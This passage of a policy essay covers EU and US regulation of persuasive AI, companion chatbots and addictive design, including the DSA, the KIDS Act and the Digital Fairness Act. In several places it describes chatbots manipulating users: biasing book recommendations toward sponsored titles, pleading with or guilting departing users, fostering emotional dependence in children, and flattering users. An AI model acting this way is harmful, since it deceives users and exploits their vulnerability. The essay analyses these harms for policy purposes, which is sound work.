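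OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions is its weakest reason for not tracking persuasion. Defending against cyberattacks also requires society-wide effort, since every hospital and water company has to patch its own software, yet OpenAI still tracks its models' cyber capabilities. The solutions it names also address a different danger. A label marking an image as AI-generated may expose a forged photograph, but someone chatting with ChatGPT already knows that an AI is writing the replies.

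OpenAI's position is stronger for models made by others. A campaign could make a small open model much more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and no rule OpenAI set for itself would prevent that.

### Manipulation in other frameworks and the EU code

Other companies reached different conclusions from much the same research. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the critical level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected as a result. Two months later the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

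The threshold is still high, but even one that no model has reached has some value, because the company has to keep testing its models against it. The restriction to high-stakes settings also makes sense. A chatbot that steers patients away from chemotherapy should cause more concern than an equally persuasive one that steers readers towards a novel they won't enjoy.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. That position was easier to defend before the large experiments of 2025. Researchers can now measure immediate persuasion quite precisely, though they still know little about how it leads to severe harm.

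The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess their most capable models for four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. For each risk, signatories must define tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do.

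OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. OpenAI thereby agreed to assess a large part of persuasion risks for European regulators, within four months of dropping persuasion from its own framework. The code also covers risks to democracy and fundamental rights, so a risk can qualify under the code without involving thousands of deaths.

However, signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. According to the European Parliament's briefing, following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models. The code's definition also fits election interference better than companion apps. An app that makes each user feel guilty for leaving does not obviously "target" a large population, even if it has millions of users. The systemic-risk duties apply to the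 largest models, so they do not cover the small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues made persuasive.

### One model with different instructions

It is hard to classify a model by either method when it can persuade strongly if told to but hardly at all in ordinary use. The bookselling chatbots are the clearest example. Under one set of instructions, they nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page, while the same models barely changed it under another. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of hidden arguments in everyday chats.

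Capability tests are designed to find the upper limit of what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, tries to measure the most a determined adversary could get out of a model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools. This is sensible for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe, but for persuasion it gives every product built on the model the same grade, whether the product plans dinners or sells loans. A regulator who had used the overt conversation to predict the effect of the hidden campaign would have overestimated it about tenfold.

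Classifying systems by intended use can separate the dinner planner from the campaign chatbot. But it depends on a declared purpose, and companies often don't want to declare the instructions that matter most. A provider that secretly told its assistant to argue against a referendum proposal would be unlikely to say so in the manual. A regulator that obtained the hidden instructions could try to use them to prove the real purpose. The bookselling chatbot could stay off the high-risk list even if its owner openly declared that it was built to push sponsored titles.

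Lawmakers have already combined intended use and capability in one rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July amendments, includes the new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban on selling such a system applies if making these images is its intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards, so calling the product a general image editor doesn't exempt it.

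A similar rule for chatbots might cover those that start to deceive customers after a shop gives them one line of instructions. Safeguards are feasible in at least some cases. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a simple instruction to be accurate made a model far worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

The forbidden output would be hard to define. An investigator can usually recognise a fake nude from the picture and the lack of consent. But the bookselling chatbots mostly told the truth, so an investigator would have to compare many conversations or read their instructions to find the bias.

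## Regulating by platform reach or by design feature

The EU can also restrict persuasive software without assigning an AI system to a risk tier. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts the heaviest duties on services with the most users. Two laws that the European Commission proposed in autumn 2026 would ban or limit particular design features, whatever the product is for.

Both methods replace a hard measurement with an easier one. A user threshold measures how many people a product reaches, but not how much it changes their decisions or how much harm results. Banning a feature avoids the need to measure its effect in each product by assuming that it distorts decisions wherever it appears.

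### Duties for the largest platforms

The DSA covers online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public, and search engines. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, becomes "very large" once the Commission designates it. Its owner must then:

- assess the service's systemic risks every year, including those that come from its recommender systems
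- take reasonable steps to reduce these risks
- pay for an independent audit
- offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling
- give approved researchers access to data.

Systemic risks include serious damage to physical or mental wellbeing and harm to elections or minors. The DSA has no formula for deciding when a risk is large enough to matter. The company makes the first judgement, but the Commission can reject it and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

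A feed without profiling probably has the least effect on political opinions, since switching off the algorithm for existing users of Facebook, Instagram and X did not significantly change their opinions. The option may still suit people who want to scroll less.

The duty to reduce risks could achieve more because it can change the feed for everyone at once, which can also change what politicians gain from writing angry posts.

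### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, in May 2024. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said both cases concern, among other things, harm to minors from algorithms and addictive design. It also reported a preliminary finding from February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA.

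That finding covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (East Money [东方财富网], 2026), a Chinese news report that doesn't name the platform. TikTok can answer a preliminary finding or offer to change its design, and only a final decision can lead to a fine. East Money still described the finding as preliminary on 10 November 2026. The Commission is examining the same question in proceedings against Snapchat, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

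The AI Act imposes no specific duties on TikTok for its feed, but the feed's design could cost the company billions under the DSA. DSA enforcement is slow, however. The Commission took two years to reach a preliminary view on TikTok.

### Chatbots and small services

The DSA fits chatbots badly. A chatbot generates its own answers and usually shows them to one person, so it is hard to classify as an online platform. A service where users publish characters for others to talk to comes closer. ChatGPT's search function might count as a search engine. OpenAI put that function's EU audience at about 120 million people a month in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation, and the Commission then began assessing whether to designate it.

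Most companion apps would have too few users to face the strictest duties, however the Commission treats ChatGPT. Suppose a companion app has 2 million users in the EU and seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, while a video feed has 100 million and seriously harms one in 100,000. The app harms 2,000 people and the feed harms 1,000, but only the feed's owner has to assess systemic risks. User counts also don't measure how long people spend on an app. Five million people who talk to a companion for 90 minutes a day spend twice as much total time on it as 45 million people spend on an app they use for five minutes a day.

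Only large services can measure rare harms well. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a company that compares two versions of a chatbot on 10 million people each can detect a 3% rise. A company with 50,000 users could put 25,000 in each group and would expect about 38 such people in each. Chance alone could produce a difference of 17, so the number would have to rise by nearly half before the company could be confident that the new version had caused the increase. A duty to monitor rare harms is therefore most useful for companies above a reach threshold. For small companion apps, regulators need a rule that doesn't depend on such statistics.

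### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed such a rule, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (Future of Life Institute, *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, 2026). The Act covers social media, video platforms, games and chatbots, and Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out the main duties in Article 14. Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can access would have to:

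- avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- stop using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
- assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards.

Social networks, video platforms and games would not be allowed to turn on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring risks after launch. Company size is a poor guide to reach, because a few dozen people can run an app with millions of users. But the exemption matters less for suicide than for attachment, because a small app could rarely use statistics to link suicides to its design, while attachment is common enough to show up in a modest survey.

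*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that the proposal sets a minimum age for social media but treats chatbots differently. Others wanted stricter limits. MEPs called for a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). An expert report for the Commission recommended barring under-13s from unsupervised access to companions and requiring providers to prove their products safe (MLex, *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*, 2026).

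A rule limited to companion apps would miss many of the children concerned. Galissaire describes a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Of those who used generative AI at all, 14% said they confided in it. The survey included 970 people aged 11 to 17, so the 14% figure comes from a small group, but it supports the decision to put ChatGPT and companion apps under the same duties.

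### Whether the KIDS Act would prevent attachment

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that under the law chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). This restriction would probably prevent only part of the attachment, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues emotional topics increased people's wish for AI companionship slightly more than a friendly manner did. A child could still tell a polite, businesslike chatbot about a lonely day at school, and Article 14 would not and should not prevent that.

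The limit on memory has weaker support. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial with adults, a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions made little difference to how close users felt to it, though memory could matter more to a 13-year-old over a year. According to Roeingh, the Commission's reasons also include the sensitive information a chatbot accumulates. A memory limit helps with that even if it has no effect on attachment.

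Memory can also protect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts in the evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that has no record of them. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but to use it, a provider would have to search a child's past conversations for signs of danger, and would therefore probably still hold much of the sensitive information.

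Article 14 of the KIDS Act has the advantage of covering "system behaviours" as well as features. If a chatbot learns to give sulky replies when users leave, and nobody planned this, the AI Act's ban on manipulation may not apply. The KIDS Act would address the behaviour itself. Roeingh objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, where such behaviour often begins. That gap seems smaller than it sounds, since a provider responsible for the behaviour has a reason to fix the training.

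### Testing for dependence that takes months to appear

Roeingh also asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. An AI companion tells a child that it missed her, remembers that she was lonely yesterday and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, and a reviewer who reads one conversation will probably approve it.

The worry seems justified, since Kirk and colleagues detected a lasting effect on the wish for AI companionship only after repeated conversations. A provider that tested new versions in one-hour sessions would miss it. Most companies could run a four-week trial, but that would still miss effects that take a year to appear. Few ethics committees would approve a trial on children to test whether a design makes them dependent.

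Testing how a model behaves is quicker than testing how that behaviour affects users. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, without waiting for anyone to become attached. A regulator could require such a score before launch and check it again after each update, using conversations that simulate weeks of use. However, only one trial, with British adults, links the score to dependence. Moderately friendly model versions also had stronger effects on attachment than the friendliest one, so capping the score might not push companies in the right direction.

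The word "likely" is also ambiguous. The researchers estimated that friendly versions produced one extra case of growing desire with fading enjoyment for every 23 users, or more than 43,000 cases among a million users. A provider could reply that 22 users in 23 were unaffected, so dependence was unlikely for any one child. That argument gets stronger for rarer and more serious harms. The text needs to make clear whether "likely" refers to a typical user or to a whole population.

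### Deceptive interfaces in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, would also protect adults. It would repeal the directive on unfair commercial practices and replace its 27 national versions with one regulation. The directive predates what the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the "data and attention economy".

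Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar rule, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a companion app with a thousand users. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it doesn't require significant harm.

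The proposal adds a blacklist of ten practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. East Money's report lists them from a leaked draft. Six resemble patterns that researchers have tested:

| Blacklisted practice | Closest experimental result |
|---|---|
| Making it harder to cancel than to sign up | Obstruction was among the most effective patterns |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | Late fees raised spending by almost 21% on StubHub |
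| Confusing double negatives | Trick questions were among the most effective patterns |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Loaded language worked moderately well |
| False claims about stock or popularity | Popularity claims worked moderately well |
| Repeated scarcity warnings at checkout | Urgent "act now" messages did not work |

The other four are false suggestions that the user has no choice, pre-ticked extras, repeated requests to reverse a decision, and fake notifications that someone has been in touch. The list fits the experiments fairly well. The last row is not a strong objection, because banning an ineffective pattern such as false urgency does not harm honest traders.

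All ten listed practices come from shops and apps with buttons, and they fit conversation less well. A companion chatbot that pleads with a departing user might count as asking them to reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so this could apply even if the user buys nothing. But the list doesn't cover the reply that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. It also doesn't cover a bookselling chatbot that describes sponsored titles at length and the others in a flat sentence. Regulators would have to challenge both under the general ban, case by case.

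The Commission could extend the digital part of the blacklist by delegated act, without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and want the power to cover the whole blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the Commission may go, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council. A flexible list would be valuable for chatbots because a company can replace one manipulative sentence with another in an afternoon, while legislators need years to respond.

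The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable, to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. A lonely adult with a decent income might qualify, though the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't cover them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Much of that would not be grave enough to meet the test. The experiments on dark patterns also suggest that the test would miss some susceptible people, since susceptibility had little to do with personal characteristics.

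### Addictive features and simulated relationships

Before these two proposals, no EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that companies design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee encouraging it. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app every day) and certain AI interactions. For adults, companies' main duty is to let users turn these features off.

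The leaked draft was more specific about the AI interactions. East Money reports that it covered systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting, and would have given users the right to turn this function off. Under the two proposals, providers would have to avoid such behaviour with minors where it is likely to create dependence, but could offer it to adults who do not object.

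An off switch for autoplay is easy to imagine. A chatbot's friendliness is harder to switch off because it comes from training and is a matter of degree, although Kirk and colleagues did adjust it in an open model. In a general assistant, a setting for plain, impersonal replies could be useful to someone who wants help with a tax return. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is the product, and a subscriber who wanted to switch it off would cancel instead. Many people would probably also leave flattery on, since a slight majority in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

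The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the whole proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Ongoing compliance would cost businesses about €678 million a year, according to East Money. The benefit includes the value of lost time, which is not mentioned in the AI Act's definition of significant harm. The estimate depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to each hour that people wish they had spent differently.

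Neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet. In October, before publication, the German government objected that the Commission had not shown why a regulation should replace the existing directive. If the proposal passes, companies would have 12 months to comply.

### The dispute over addictive design

ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that nobody can diagnose it, and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

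Grady is right about the diagnosis, since the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. But a consumer law doesn't have to depend on proof that anyone is ill. It usually deals with decisions people would not have made if a trader had treated them fairly, and the best evidence on feeds is of that kind. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

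The objection is stronger against the list of features. That estimate covers whole apps, so it can't show how much autoplay or streaks contribute. AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a study that checked Instagram and TikTok against 55 questions and found at least 40 addiction-promoting elements on each. The count shows how common these elements are, but not whether removing any of them would reduce the time users spend on the apps. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns one at a time, and regulators would have better evidence if someone did the same for addictive features, which platforms could do within weeks.

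Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the same problem as with cookie banners, where confusing settings annoy people and lead to proposals to weaken the law.

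Defaults could determine how much Article 17 achieves. Suppose autoplay and streaks add ten minutes to the average user's day. If 5% of users switch them off, average use falls by 30 seconds. If the features start switched off and 40% of users turn them on, it falls by six minutes. These percentages are invented, but only about a quarter of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the chronological feed, even though it was a click away.

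In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents wanted the features off by default for everyone and 78% wanted this for minors, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal specifies that the 58% were a share of those who already supported EU action, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

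An off switch still has an advantage over a warning label. People must remember a warning and apply it each time, and the label on sponsored books shows how seldom that works. Turning off streaks once is enough, as long as the app keeps the setting. The blacklist would help by stopping the app from repeatedly prompting users about it. If streaks were off by default, people who never open the settings, including those with the least self-control, would also benefit, and anyone who enjoys streaks could still turn them on.

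### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states began regulating companion chatbots before the Commission made its proposals. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | At the start and at least every three hours | Where a reasonable person could be misled |
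| Extra rules for minors | None | Reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and limits on sexual content |
| Suicide and self-harm | Provider needs a procedure for detecting it and referring users to help | Provider must publish its procedure and, from July 2027, report on it every year |
| Who can take a company to court | The state's attorney general | Users who suffer an injury |

Neither law bans AI companions from simulating a relationship. An early version of the California bill would have barred unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision. The repeated notices resemble those the Commission expects from companion apps under the AI Act, and they are just as unlikely to prevent attachment. Because the notices are three hours apart, only the longest conversations trigger one.

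The crisis procedures are more promising for harm that affects a few users. They apply to companies of any size, and they direct help to the person in danger without anyone having to work out whether the chatbot caused the danger. California's annual reports could also provide figures on companion apps comparable to those OpenAI published for ChatGPT. But a procedure that starts when a user mentions suicide does not address the months of growing dependence that some families say came before.

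A US Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), takes another approach and defines the harms it covers by their outcome. They include foreseeable physical harm such as suicide, financial harm, and severe psychological harm to a child, but only where use of a chatbot proximately caused them. This avoids arguments about which features are addictive, but families must still show what would have happened without the chatbot, the same problem that made the Character.AI cases so hard to assess.

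The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies more on parents. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) calls the bill flawed but supports its emphasis on parental controls, which can suit different families better than a ban. However, parents can only control use they know about. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used generative AI every week, but only 26% of parents with children of that age thought their child did.
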